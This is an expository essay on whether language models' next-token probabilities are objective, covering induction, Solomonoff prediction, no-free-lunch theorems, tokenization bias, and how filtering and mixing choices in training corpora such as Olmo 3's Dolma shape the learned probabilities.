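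Zipf's law approximately describes word frequencies in a corpus, but nobody thinks it ultimately explains why people use those words. Suppes (1970), in *Probabilistic Grammars for Natural Languages*, made the same limited claim for the frequencies of grammatical constructions. This seems right for next-token probabilities too, since a regularity in a body of text can be real without explaining why the writers wrote what they did.

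More recent work separates some of what goes into a sentence's probability. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, treat a sentence s as the result of a message m that someone wants to express, and a variable g that records whether they express it grammatically:

P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m),

where the sum runs over all messages and both values of g. The term P(m) can outweigh grammar. GPT-2, a language model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "The moon emerge" a higher probability than the grammatical "The moons emerge", presumably because people on Earth rarely write about several moons.

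Hu and colleagues tested the framework on 280,000 pairs of sentences in English and Chinese. When the two sentences of an English pair differed only slightly, the models scored the grammatical one higher about 80% of the time. When the researchers compared random grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from the whole English pool, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even with corrections for length and word frequency. Chomsky had predicted in 1957 that ranking sentences by probability would mix grammatical and ungrammatical ones throughout the list. Hu and colleagues accept this, but attribute the mixing to differences between the sentences' messages, not to a failure to learn grammar.

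Their formula also gives a reason to doubt that a language as a whole has a true distribution. P(m) depends on what a group of people wants to talk about, not on the rules of English. If everyone lost interest in the Moon tomorrow, the probabilities of many English sentences would change without any change in English grammar.

### An ideal predictor and a fair coin

Corielli constructs a case in which it is clear which distribution a model should match, and the model matches the text-only distribution perfectly, yet its prediction is still misleading. All texts consist of 0s and 1s. Some sources alternate strictly between the two, and others toss a fair coin for every token. Corielli lets the source change partway through a text, but for simplicity we can assume it stays the same.

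Suppose a third of all texts come from alternating sources, two-thirds come from coins, and the prefix is 0101. Once the first token is in place, an alternating source is certain to produce the other three, and a coin produces them one time in eight. The alternating sources therefore have a weight of 1/3 and the coins a weight of 2/3 × 1/8, or 1/12. The posterior probability that the source alternates, which is its probability once we take the prefix into account, is 1/3 ÷ (1/3 + 1/12), or 0.8. The ideal predictor then gives the next 0 a probability of

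0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

If the source is in fact a coin, the situation-specific probability is 0.5. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, but the entropy of the prediction is only

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

Corielli calls the difference, here 0.531 bits, the sufficiency gap. More data or a larger network would not reduce it, because the predictor already makes the best possible use of the prefix. The gap also cannot be calculated from the predictor's probabilities alone, because they are the same whether or not the source is a coin. The probabilities do depend on the mix of texts in the archive. If only a tenth of the texts alternated, the same prefix would give a posterior of 0.47 and a prediction of 0.74.

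Raising the temperature doesn't solve the problem. At T = 2, the prediction of 0.9 becomes 0.75, which is closer to the true probability if the source is a coin. But if the source alternates, the higher temperature raises the probability of an impossible token from 0.1 to 0.25.

Information from outside the text can help. Suppose a signal reports which kind of source is at work and is right with probability γ, whichever kind it is. If π is the posterior before the signal, and the signal reports a coin, the new posterior for an alternating source is

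(1 − γ)π ÷ [(1 − γ)π + γ(1 − π)].

This is below 1/2 exactly when γ is greater than π. If the posterior is 0.8, the signal must be more than 80% reliable for a coin to be the more probable source.

| Reliability of a signal reporting a coin | Posterior for an alternating source | Probability of the alternating token | Entropy in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (no information) | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.469 |
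| 0.7 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.689 |
| 0.8 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.811 |
| 0.9 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 0.931 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |

The signal could be a retrieved document, a calculator's output or a person's correction. Corielli adds that the model must have learned how to use this kind of evidence. A relevant document in the prompt has no such effect if the model hasn't learned what documents like it imply about the next token.

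### Right on average

A defender of the predictor can reply that 0.9 is the correct probability of 0 given only the prefix 0101. Among all the texts that begin with 0101, 80% come from alternating sources and always continue with 0, and 20% come from coins and continue with 0 half the time. The next token is therefore 0 in 90% of cases, and no other prediction based on the prefix alone has a lower average loss. Always predicting 0.5 would be right for every coin but would give an average loss of 1 bit, compared with 0.469 bits for the ideal predictor.

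It is also hard to fault a predictor for lacking information it wasn't given. A weather forecaster who gives a 70% chance of rain hasn't made a mistake just because a complete description of the atmosphere would have made rain certain. Every forecast based on partial information differs in this way from one based on complete information, so Corielli's example doesn't show a defect specific to language models.

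The objection is still right in two respects. First, the probability of 0.9 describes a mixture of sources and is wrong for each of them, since the correct values are 1 and 0.5. People who consult a model usually have one situation in mind, so the average may not be what they need. Second, the guarantee holds only for texts that come from the sources in the same proportions as the archive. If half of the 0101 prefixes a user submitted came from coins, the next token would be 0 in 75% of cases, and a prediction of 0.9 would be too high even on average.

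### When prediction requires tracking the world

Averaging over circumstances has a cost when the text does contain evidence about them, and this gives a model some reason to keep different states of the world apart. Dalla Riva (2026), in *Task Ecologies and the Evolution of World-Tracking Representations in Large Language Models*, works out exactly when it does. The analysis starts with a finite set of world states, each with its own next-token distribution after every prefix. A model's encoding assigns a code k to each state and may give several states the same code. The best prediction for states that share a code is the weighted average of their distributions, as in the coin example. With z now standing for the world state, the lowest achievable loss is

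H(x | c, z) + I(x; z | c, k).

The first term is the uncertainty about the next token that remains when the prefix and the world state are known. The second is the information the world state adds about the next token when the prefix and the code are already known. It is zero only if all states with the same code have the same next-token distributions after essentially every prefix in the training text.

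After 0101 in the coin example, a predictor that could tell the sources apart would have an average loss of 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 bits. Giving both sources the same code raises the loss to 0.469 bits, so the second term is the difference, 0.269 bits. Training would favour a model that distinguished the sources if something in the text revealed which was which.

Dalla Riva checked the formula on small collections where every quantity can be calculated, including passages from *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* and the *Communist Manifesto* in several languages. The language of the passage served as the world state. The measured excess loss matched the formula exactly. This doesn't show which distinctions a large model learns in practice, because the theorem concerns the best possible loss, not how training proceeds.

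The result also limits what a model can learn about the world by predicting text. If two states lead to the same next-token probabilities after every possible prefix, a model can't learn to tell them apart from any corpus. If language could express the difference but the training text never depends on it, a model can treat the states as the same and still reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose the texts in a corpus would continue in the same way whether the tea came from Assam or Kenya. A model could match the text-only distribution perfectly without distinguishing the two, and make errors when a tea merchant asked a question that depended on the difference.

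## Can a predictor learn from text without assumptions of its own?

If a chosen corpus determined a probability for every token after every prefix, next-token probabilities would be objective in the sense that the evidence alone would fix them. For a common prefix such as "The tea was", counting the tokens that follow it comes close to doing this. For a prefix that never occurs in the corpus, a predictor has to extend patterns from text it has seen to text it hasn't, which philosophers call induction. The evidence alone fixes those probabilities only if the predictor can do this without assuming anything that the text doesn't contain.

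### Hume and Goodman

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume argued that people who infer the future from the past rely on the principle that nature is uniform. Logic can't prove this principle, because we can suppose without contradiction that nature will change. Experience can't support it either, since anyone who argues that nature will stay uniform because it always has been already assumes the principle.

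In the 1950s, the philosopher Nelson Goodman argued that even a guarantee that unobserved cases resemble observed ones wouldn't tell us what to predict. He called an object "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald observed so far is both green and grue. We predict that the next emerald will be green if we extend the first pattern, and blue if we extend the second. A corpus has the same ambiguity. If "hot" follows "The tea was" in 70% of cases in the corpus, the rule that this rate holds in all texts has the same loss on the training text as the rule that the rate is 70% inside the corpus and 10% outside it.

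### No free lunch

In the 1990s, the computer scientist David Wolpert turned this kind of doubt into what became known as the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) illustrates them with someone who tries to predict, on each of three mornings, whether the day's oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories. A prediction method has to specify a guess for each of seven situations (one before any oatmeal, two after one bowl and four after two bowls), so there are 2⁷, or 128, methods. Each method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Every method is therefore wrong half the time on average across the eight histories, including the one that expects more of the same and the one that always expects a change.

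Wolpert concluded that "all learning algorithms are equivalent" on average. Even cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the model that does best on data held back from training, would then perform no better than choosing the model that does worst. The comparison covers only unseen cases because, according to *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), an algorithm's ability to reproduce its training data is usually not of interest and could give misleading results.

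Critics object that the average counts all eight histories equally. If all histories are equally probable, the chance of tasty oatmeal tomorrow is 1/2 whatever happened before, so the past contains no information about the future. Equal weighting therefore amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. Wolpert replied that people who use a learning algorithm must show that the world suits it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert must also justify the equal weights.

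A weaker claim holds without equal weights. For every method that takes only data as input, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. The philosopher Hilary Putnam proved a version of this in 1963, and his construction works on language models. Suppose we start with any prefix, run OLMo 2 1B on it, append the token to which the model gives the lowest probability, and repeat. With a vocabulary of 100,278 tokens, the lowest probability is at most 1/100,278, so the model's loss is at least 16.6 bits on every appended token. A short program that runs the model and picks the least probable token would predict the same text perfectly. We can ignore such a text because nobody would write it, but that is a fact about writers and doesn't follow from logic.

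### Justification relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that every purely data-driven method has an inductive bias, but deny that this leaves all methods equally unjustified. They draw on the philosopher Elliott Sober, who identified a mistake in Hume's reasoning. Every inductive inference needs some assumption, but it doesn't follow that they all need the same one, such as the uniformity of nature. Scientists usually rely on specific assumptions about what they are studying. Each of these also needs support, and Sterkenburg and Grünwald concede that the demand for reasons may go on forever.

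Many standard learning algorithms take two inputs, the data and a model that expresses the user's assumptions. A Bayesian method, for example, gives no answer until someone supplies a prior. Once the model is fixed, mathematicians can prove that some ways of using the data are better than others. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) explains that such proofs justify a method only relative to a model, and that no model has an absolute justification.

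Pretraining also requires more than a corpus, since developers must supply a network design and a training procedure. A probability of 0.7 may be well justified given a particular corpus and network, but the theorems show that the corpus alone cannot justify it.

### A preference for simple patterns

A preference for simplicity may be so widely useful that it hardly counts as a choice. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue for this view in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given piece of data. A million repetitions of "01" have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Most strings have no such short program. If all strings of a given length are weighted equally, the probability that a program at least k bits shorter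 than the string can produce it is at most 2¹⁻ᵏ, or 1 in 512 for a saving of 10 bits. Wolpert's equally weighted average therefore consists almost entirely of patternless data, while real data sets are highly compressible.

Goldblum and colleagues tested whether language models share the preference for simplicity. They generated number sequences from small formulas, such as (2 + i) × i, which gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. Versions of GPT-3, a language model from 2020, gave sequences exponentially lower probability as the length of their shortest formula grew. GPT-3 could have learned this from its training text, so they also examined untrained copies of the smaller GPT-2 with random parameters. They had these networks generate binary strings of length 10 and defined each string's complexity as the length of its repeating pattern. Strings such as 0000000000 and 0101010101 were exponentially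 more probable than strings with longer patterns.

The experiment with untrained networks is strong evidence against assumption-free learning, because the networks had a bias before they were trained on any text. It also helps explain why the bias does little harm, since real data tend to have simple patterns too. But people know that about real data from experience, so Hume's question about relying on experience still applies. The result also depends on how simplicity is measured. For the number sequences, Goldblum and colleagues chose formulas built from addition, multiplication and integer division. With other basic operations, some sequences would rank differently in simplicity.

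### Solomonoff's universal prior

The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed the most ambitious version of this idea in 1964. Solomonoff's predictor considers every pattern that any computer program could generate and gives more weight to patterns with shorter programs. As Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains, it begins with a universal machine U, which is an idealised computer that can run any program. The prior weight of a binary string b is

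λ_U(b) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs ρ that make U print something beginning with b, and ℓ(ρ) is the length of ρ in bits. A program is minimal here if no shorter initial part of it would already have printed b. The weight is roughly the probability that U would print b if it received random coin tosses as its program. The probability that the next bit is 1 is then λ_U(b1) ÷ λ_U(b). Some programs stop printing after b, so the weights for the two continuations can add up to less than the weight for b, and one usually rescales them.

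As a simplified example, suppose only two programs print ten zeros. One is 10 bits long and continues with zeros, and the other is 15 bits long and switches to ones. Their weights are 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹⁵, a ratio of 32 to 1, so the probability of another zero is 32/33, or about 0.97.

If a computable rule produces the data, perhaps with an element of chance, the predictor's probabilities converge to those of the rule with probability 1. The predictor's total loss is also bounded relative to the rule's. Since the predictor is a weighted mixture of rules, it gives any sequence at least w times the probability that a rule with weight w gives it. Taking logarithms shows that the predictor's total loss exceeds that rule's loss by at most −log₂ w bits. For a rule with weight 2⁻²⁰, the excess is at most 20 bits, however long the sequence.

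The guarantee covers only rules that a computer could follow. In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) calls this restriction an inductive assumption too, though a very general one, and notes that it is hard to evaluate the claim that nature is computable.

A more serious difficulty is that program length depends on the machine. Neth describes "gruesome" machines, named after Goodman's grue, on which ten zeros followed by ones have a shorter program than an endless run of zeros. Swapping the lengths of 10 and 15 bits would lower the probability of another zero from 0.97 to 0.03. Any universal machine can simulate any other by running a translation program, so the lengths of the shortest programs on two machines differ by no more than a constant. But the constant can be large. A difference of 20 bits changes a program's prior weight by a factor of 2²⁰, about a million. The theory gives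 no reason to treat one machine as the natural one.

*A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) defends the approach by arguing that the choice of machine matters only for short sequences. One can lengthen a sequence by putting existing knowledge, even all of science, before the new data. Sterkenburg argues that longer sequences don't always remove the differences between machines. For any given sequence, one can choose two machines that assign it probabilities with as large a ratio as one likes. Even when the two machines are fixed, there are infinite sequences on which their predictions never converge.

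Solomonoff's predictor is also impossible to run, because no computer can calculate its probabilities exactly. Putnam showed that no computable predictor can learn every computable pattern, because a program could use the predictor's own probabilities to generate a sequence on which it always fails. Defenders reply that computers can approximate Solomonoff's predictor. Neth argues that this leaves them with a dilemma, because different approximations don't always converge with more data. They must either accept a predictor that nobody can use or give up the argument that the choice of machine eventually stops mattering. That argument is also unavailable for language models, because a computer does calculate their probabilities.

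Sterkenburg also doubts that the theory justifies a preference for simplicity. The guarantee holds because the mixture gives some weight to every rule in a very wide class. Other weightings that don't favour short programs as clearly have the same guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't explain why simplicity in particular should lead to good predictions.

### Do data wash out the prior?

The reply that assumptions matter less as evidence accumulates doesn't depend on Solomonoff's theory. Statisticians say that the data "wash out" the prior, and a coin of unknown bias shows how. A Beta(a, b) prior affects predictions in the same way as a heads and b tails seen in advance. After h heads in n tosses, the probability of heads on the next toss is

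(a + h) / (a + b + n).

When a and b are equal, this is Carnap's formula for two outcomes. Under Beta(1, 1), all biases are equally likely, while Beta(50, 50) represents a fairly firm expectation that the coin is close to fair.

| Data | Prediction with Beta(1, 1) | Prediction with Beta(50, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 heads in 10 tosses | 0.667 | 0.518 |
| 70 heads in 100 | 0.696 | 0.600 |
| 700 heads in 1,000 | 0.700 | 0.682 |
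| 7,000 heads in 10,000 | 0.700 | 0.698 |

The prediction depends mostly on the choice of prior after ten tosses but hardly at all after 10,000, when two people who started with very different priors would both give a probability of about 0.70. For common prefixes, this is a good defence of language models. If "The tea was" occurs 10,000 times in a corpus, almost any sensible learner will give nearly the same probability to "hot".

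This defence holds only under certain conditions. Someone who is certain that the coin is fair gives zero probability to every other bias and will still predict 0.5 after 10,000 tosses, whatever the results. The two Beta priors also share the assumption that the order of the tosses doesn't matter. Someone who expected the coin's bias to change at toss 10,001 could agree with both priors about all the data so far but disagree about the next toss. Later tosses would settle that disagreement, but the data would still fit a change at some point after those.

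A predictor can differ little from a better rule in total and still differ greatly from it on a particular token. If the predictor's total excess loss is at most 20 bits, the average over trillions of tokens is negligible, but all 20 bits could fall on one token. The predictor would then give that token about a millionth of the probability that the better rule gave it.

### Why counting cannot set most of the numbers

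The coin example works because every toss is evidence about the same quantity. If a learner treated each prefix as a separate coin, it would learn nothing about what follows "The rooibos was" from 10,000 occurrences of "The tea was". For a prefix that never occurred, it would keep its prior probabilities however large the corpus became.

Most long prefixes never appear in the training corpus, even if we count only the plausible ones. With ten plausible tokens at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible prefixes of 20 tokens, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could contain no more than about one in 6.7 million of them. Stock phrases and copied passages do recur, but developers usually delete repeated text before training. So for a typical page of new writing, the model's probabilities come from generalisation, with few or no counts of the full prefix to correct them.

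In *Nothing New Under the Sun*, Pietsch gives two sentences that show how much this leaves open. Suppose a corpus consists of "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'" and "the English token 'cat' translates to the French 'chat'". The last word may have changed because "dog" became "cat", because "German" became "French", because "word" became "token", or because of some combination of these. Given the prefix "the English word 'dog' translates to the French", a learner that attributes the change to the language will predict "chat", and one that attributes it to the animal will predict "Hund". Both learners fit the corpus perfectly, but both predict the wrong word, since the French for "dog" is "chien".

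More text would rule out both of these rules. A real corpus contains many translations, and a network uses the same parameters for all of them, so evidence about one prefix affects its predictions for others. This is the best form of the washing-out reply. The corpus contains very few examples of any one long prefix but an enormous amount of evidence about how words resemble one another, and similar learners may come to agree about the resemblances. Still, the network's design determines how evidence about one prefix changes its predictions for another. Pietsch acknowledges that even the largest corpora are sparse and that some mechanism has to favour simple models. One such mechanism is a layer with fewer units than the layers before it, which forces the network to compress what it has learned.

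### Assumptions built into real models

A model's vocabulary can affect its predictions even when the corpus and the learning are perfect. Phan, Havasi and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *Understanding and Mitigating Tokenization Bias in Language Models*, using texts made only of the letters A and B. Suppose that the letter after an A is B in 30% of cases and A in 70%. The vocabulary is "AA", "A" and "B", and the tokenizer, which divides the text into tokens, always takes the longest token that fits. It therefore splits AAAB into "AA", "A" and "B". Because it would merge two A's into "AA", the token "A" can only be followed by "B", so a perfectly trained model gives B a probability of 100% after that token instead of 30%.

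The single token "A" can then occur only where the next letter is B, because the software would have merged two As into "AA". A perfectly trained model learns this and gives "B" a probability of 100% after the token "A". Someone who types the letter A and asks how likely B is to come next will get 100% instead of 30%. More training data doesn't help, because B does follow the token "A" 100% of the time.

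Both figures are correct, but the 30% is conditional on the letter A, while the 100% is conditional on the tokeniser having left that A as a separate token. To recover the 30%, one adds up the probabilities of all the ways of dividing the text into tokens that are compatible with what the user typed. Of the texts that begin with the letter A, 70% begin with the token "AA" and 30% with the token "A". Only the second group continues with B, so the probability of B after the letter A is 30%.

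The same problem affects real models when a prompt stops partway through what would normally be one token, as often happens in unfinished computer code. The model can then give the right completion almost no probability. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2024) reports that a correction of this kind improved results by 18% on tests of filling gaps in code, without any retraining. Because the correction exists, tokenisation is more like a unit of measurement than a belief about language, but a next-token probability is still incomplete without its vocabulary.

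The order in which a model reads its text should matter even less. By the chain rule, a text has the same probability whether one calculates it from left to right, from right to left or in any other fixed order. Suppose the first of two words is "tea" with probability 0.02, and "hot" follows it with probability 0.5. The pair then has a probability of 0.01. From right to left, if the second word is "hot" with probability 0.04 and "tea" precedes it with probability 0.25, the result is again 0.01.

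In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved the general result and then tested whether trained models conform to it. They trained 27 versions of GPT-2 on the same 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience papers, using three model sizes, three reading orders (forwards, backwards and a fixed scrambled order) and three random starting points for each combination. They measured perplexity (e raised to the power of the average loss in nats) on 9,413 passages that the models hadn't seen. If all the models had learned the same distribution, their perplexities would have been the same.

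The models' perplexities differed. Passages that were hard for the forward models were also hard for the backward models, with correlations above 0.99, but the forward models had slightly lower perplexity. The gap grew with model size, from about 0.2 standard deviations for the smallest models to about 0.7 for the largest. The scrambled models did worse by more than two standard deviations at every size. Luo and colleagues traced the differences to attention, the mechanism that sets how much each earlier token affects a network's prediction. In the forward and backward models, attention gave more weight to tokens that were very near or very far away, while the scrambled models had a different pattern.

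The scrambled text contained exactly the same information as the original, so a learner without assumptions about position would have had no reason to do worse on it. Scrambling puts related words in unusual places, which understandably makes learning harder. A bias towards nearby words is sensible for language, and the study shows that the network and its training supply part of that bias, at least in models of up to 774 million parameters. Larger models might come closer to the theory, although the gap between the forward and backward models in this study widened as they grew.

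### Is machine learning free of theory?

These results bear on a debate among philosophers of science about whether machine learning needs a theory of its subject. Pietsch holds that language models learn by induction without any hypotheses about language. Developers decide how many layers and units a network has, but in Pietsch's view such choices only frame the inference. Training adjusts the network step by step in response to examples, without anyone supplying a definition of a verb. Pietsch contrasts this with a method in which scientists invent bold hypotheses and try to refute them.

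Pietsch compares this learning to finding out which switch controls which lamp in an unfamiliar room by changing one switch at a time and watching what happens. Some differences between passages in a varied corpus change the next word and others don't, so a model that identifies the ones that do has a lower loss. Pietsch takes developers' preference for diverse text over repeated text as evidence that models learn this way.

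Mel Andrews rejects the idea that automating induction removes theory from it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) summarises the argument that theoretical assumptions already enter when people decide what to investigate and what to measure, so there are no theory-free data for a machine to learn from. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) quotes Andrews's description of machine learning as a field that "strives to automate inductive inference", so both sides agree that the models perform induction.

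Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, think that the two camps often argue about different questions. They use "theory" to mean knowledge of the field under study, as distinct from engineering skill. They argue that building a model can be fairly independent of such knowledge, but applying the model and interpreting its results are not. They discuss the natural and life sciences, but the distinction also applies to language models. A team can train a network on Finnish without knowing any Finnish grammar, but someone who reads the network's probabilities as facts about Finnish needs a view about how the corpus relates to the language.

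Language models can have assumptions about language even though, as Pietsch rightly says, they contain no explicit grammar, unlike earlier programs with hand-written rules. Pietsch mentions that designers introduced attention partly because distant words in a sentence often depend on each other, which is a fact about language. The method also requires what Pietsch calls homogeneity, meaning that the prefix must be sufficient in Corielli's sense, so that no unstated circumstance affects the next word. Pietsch considers this reasonable for a well-posed question but admits that it can fail.

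In earlier work, which Termine and colleagues discuss, Pietsch argued that machine learning can be free of theory internally, because nobody specifies in advance how the variables depend on one another. But Pietsch conceded that it is theory-laden externally, because somebody has to decide which variables are relevant to the question, and this concession brings the two sides closer. For a language model, much of that decision is choosing which texts it learns from.

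## Which judgements enter when a training corpus is built?

When developers assemble a corpus, they choose what a language model learns from, but outsiders can seldom examine those choices. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and found that most developers did not release their filtering scripts. The reports on GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3 did not mention filtering the training text for harmful content.

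Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, is an exception. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the institute built its corpus, Dolma 3. The institute also released the data and code, so outsiders can follow the text from the web to the finished model.

### From the web to a pool of documents

Most of Dolma 3 comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The team took 104 snapshots from 2013 to 2024, which contained 252.6 billion documents, and stripped out the page formatting. A blocklist of words in web addresses, aimed at spam and adult sites, removed about 1% of the documents. Rules against very short and very long documents removed 40%, rules against too many symbols removed 22%, and a rule against internal repetition removed 13%. The team then discarded every document that a language classifier scored below 0.65 for English. They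 also tried a set of rules for spotting suspicious sentences, and kept the two that improved the data in tests. About 15% of the documents remained after these steps.

The next step was deduplication. Two-thirds of the remaining documents were exact copies of others, often because the crawler had visited the same page repeatedly. The team kept one copy of each, then removed near-copies and long repeated passages, which left 9.7 billion documents. They did this for efficiency, because a model usually learns more per token from text without duplicates. But Ettinger and colleagues also cite evidence that widely copied documents tend to be slightly better, and their method discards that information. Godey, Antoun and colleagues (2025) used it when they trained the French and English models described in *GAPERON*. After deduplicating their English web pages, they repeated documents in proportion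 to how many copies had originally existed.

The Olmo team also collected 238 million PDF files, mainly from academic sites. They kept files containing personal information only if that type of document was meant for the public. A conference paper that names its authors' employers could stay, but a bank statement with the same names and employers had to go. This rule is a moral judgement about privacy, and the team didn't adopt it to improve any test score.

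### Quality, mixture and repetition

The team then scored every web document with a quality classifier, which they had trained to distinguish ordinary web pages from good examples. The good examples were instructions and conversations with chatbots, plus answers from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms, so "quality" here means resemblance to a helpful answer. The team sorted the documents into 24 topics, dropped the lowest-scoring 40% of each, and repeated the highest-scoring documents up to seven times. In tests on small models, this worked better than keeping a single highest-scoring portion of the data.

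To set the mixture weights, the team trained many tiny models, each on a different blend of sources and topics. They measured each model's loss on benchmarks, standard tests of question answering, mathematics and programming. They used the results to estimate how any other blend would perform, and chose the one with the lowest predicted average loss, subject to limits on repetition. The table shows how far the final mix departs from the pool of available text.

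| Source | Share of available tokens | Share of training tokens | Training tokens per available token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 87.4% | 76.1% | 0.55 |
| Academic PDFs | 10.4% | 13.6% | 0.83 |
| Program code | 1.5% | 6.9% | 3.0 |
| Mathematical web pages | 0.4% | 2.6% | 4.5 |
| Papers from a preprint server | 0.2% | 0.9% | 2.4 |
| Wikipedia and Wikibooks | 0.04% | 0.04% | 0.68 |

These weights directly affect the probabilities a model learns. Let αᵢ be the share of the training text that comes from source i, rᵢ the frequency of a prefix in that source, and pᵢ the probability of a certain word after the prefix there. In the mixed corpus, the probability of the word is

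Σ αᵢ rᵢ pᵢ ÷ Σ αᵢ rᵢ.

Suppose the word has a probability of 0.9 in an encyclopaedia and 0.2 in a forum.

| Mixture weights | Prefix equally common in both | Prefix four times as common in the forum |
|---|---|---|
| 50% encyclopaedia, 50% forum | 0.55 | 0.34 |
| 80% encyclopaedia, 20% forum | 0.76 | 0.55 |

The bottom right figure, for example, is (0.8 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 4 × 0.2) ÷ (0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4), or 0.55. It equals the top left figure because the forum uses the prefix four times as often as the encyclopaedia but has a quarter of the weight.

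Filtering and repetition work in the same way. If the two sources are the same size and the prefix is equally common in both, removing the forum raises the probability from 0.55 to 0.9. Keeping the forum but including the encyclopaedia seven times gives (7 × 0.9 + 0.2) ÷ 8, or 0.81. Each probability is the correct frequency for its corpus, and the text of both sources is unchanged. The effect would be smaller with a longer prefix that revealed the source, but many prefixes don't reveal it.

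### Midtraining and synthetic text

After pretraining its models on nearly 6 trillion tokens, the Olmo team trained them on another 100 billion, a stage it calls midtraining. Midtraining was meant to improve the models' mathematics, programming and question answering, and to prepare them for later training as assistants. Sources that Ettinger and colleagues label as synthetic make up about 57.5% of the midtraining data. Language models wrote or rewrote most of that synthetic text, and templates produced some of the rest.

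To improve scores on the MATH mathematics benchmark, for instance, the team generated 100 new problems for each of the 7,500 in the benchmark's training set. It also used OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to turn Reddit discussions into multiple-choice questions. Licensing affected which models the team used to rewrite text. Some of the best existing data had been rewritten by Meta's Llama models, whose licence would have required the new model to have "Llama" in its name, so the team produced its own versions with Alibaba's Qwen models.

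The probabilities of a base model trained this way depend both on what people write and on the output of language models that had already been through post-training. About 14% of the midtraining text is instructions with responses or step-by-step reasoning, so the model begins to learn an assistant's habits while it is still called a base model. The text also changes partway through training, which makes it harder to say which single distribution the finished model should match. Midtraining uses less than 2% of the tokens, but only a short stage that prepares the models for longer texts follows it. Ettinger and colleagues cite findings that models memorise most strongly near the end of training.

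### Whose writing do filters remove?

OpenAI built the quality filter for GPT-3 by training a classifier to distinguish books, Wikipedia and pages popular on Reddit from ordinary web pages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt this filter and ran it on 910,000 articles from American high-school newspapers. They compared the average scores of 968 schools with data on the schools and their surroundings.

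Articles from larger schools in richer, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher, but the separate effects were modest. A doubling of local home values or a 14-point increase in the urban share of the population was associated with a rise of about one percentage point in the average score. All the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. Subject matter made more difference. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored about 35 points higher than those about food.

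The scores also had little to do with other kinds of quality. Reliable and unreliable news outlets had similar scores, and Pulitzer Prize-winning poetry and plays scored below fan fiction. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that every filter reflects a "language ideology", a set of beliefs about whose language is better, and that no corpus is general-purpose. School newspapers are an unusual kind of text, and Olmo 3's classifier was trained on different examples, so the specific biases may not carry over. But any classifier of this kind gives higher scores to text that resembles the examples its makers chose.

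Filters without a reference text have uneven effects too. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) collected 10.3 million websites whose owners describe themselves on an "about" page, and applied six quality filters and four language classifiers to other pages on those sites. One filter, a set of simple rules on length, repetition and symbols that DeepMind had devised for its Gopher model, removed 47% of pages from sites about women's fashion but only 19% from sites about law. Removal rates varied less between regions, from 26% for Northern Europe to 31% for Eastern Asia. Some removals were probably sensible, since many pages in the heavily filtered topics were lists of products that had relied on pictures. The language classifiers raise a clearer problem, because they treat each page as having one language and so can discard English writing from countries where people mix English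 with other languages.

In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) estimated what share of documents in 12 corpora were in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammatical rules that many Black Americans use. Their estimates were as low as 0.007% in corpora meant to be diverse. By their count, a blocklist of offensive words removed about 8% of all documents from C4, a Google corpus, but 37% of those identified as African American Language. They also tested 16 automated filters on web text and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than White Mainstream English, their term for the variety associated with white Americans.

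That last result is weaker than it looks, because Deas and colleagues identified the dialect with a classifier built from tweets. When three native speakers checked samples from C4, they found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts the classifier was most confident about. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names, which a reasonable filter might well remove. However, removing the classifier's false positives would further lower the already low estimates of how much of the dialect whole corpora contain.

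Stranisci and Hardmeier studied how filtering changes which people a corpus mentions. They took five samples of Common Crawl, each with about 103,000 documents, matched names to a database of people, and applied seven filters. C4's blocklist removed 4.2% of the mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. A quality filter modelled on pages popular on Reddit had the opposite effect, removing 33% of the mentions of Western women and 45% of those of Western men. A developer who chooses between these filters therefore also chooses which people the corpus mentions less often. The quality filter was also poor at removing abuse. It discarded 45% of all the sentences in the test, but only 31% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful.

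### The cost of a wrong decision

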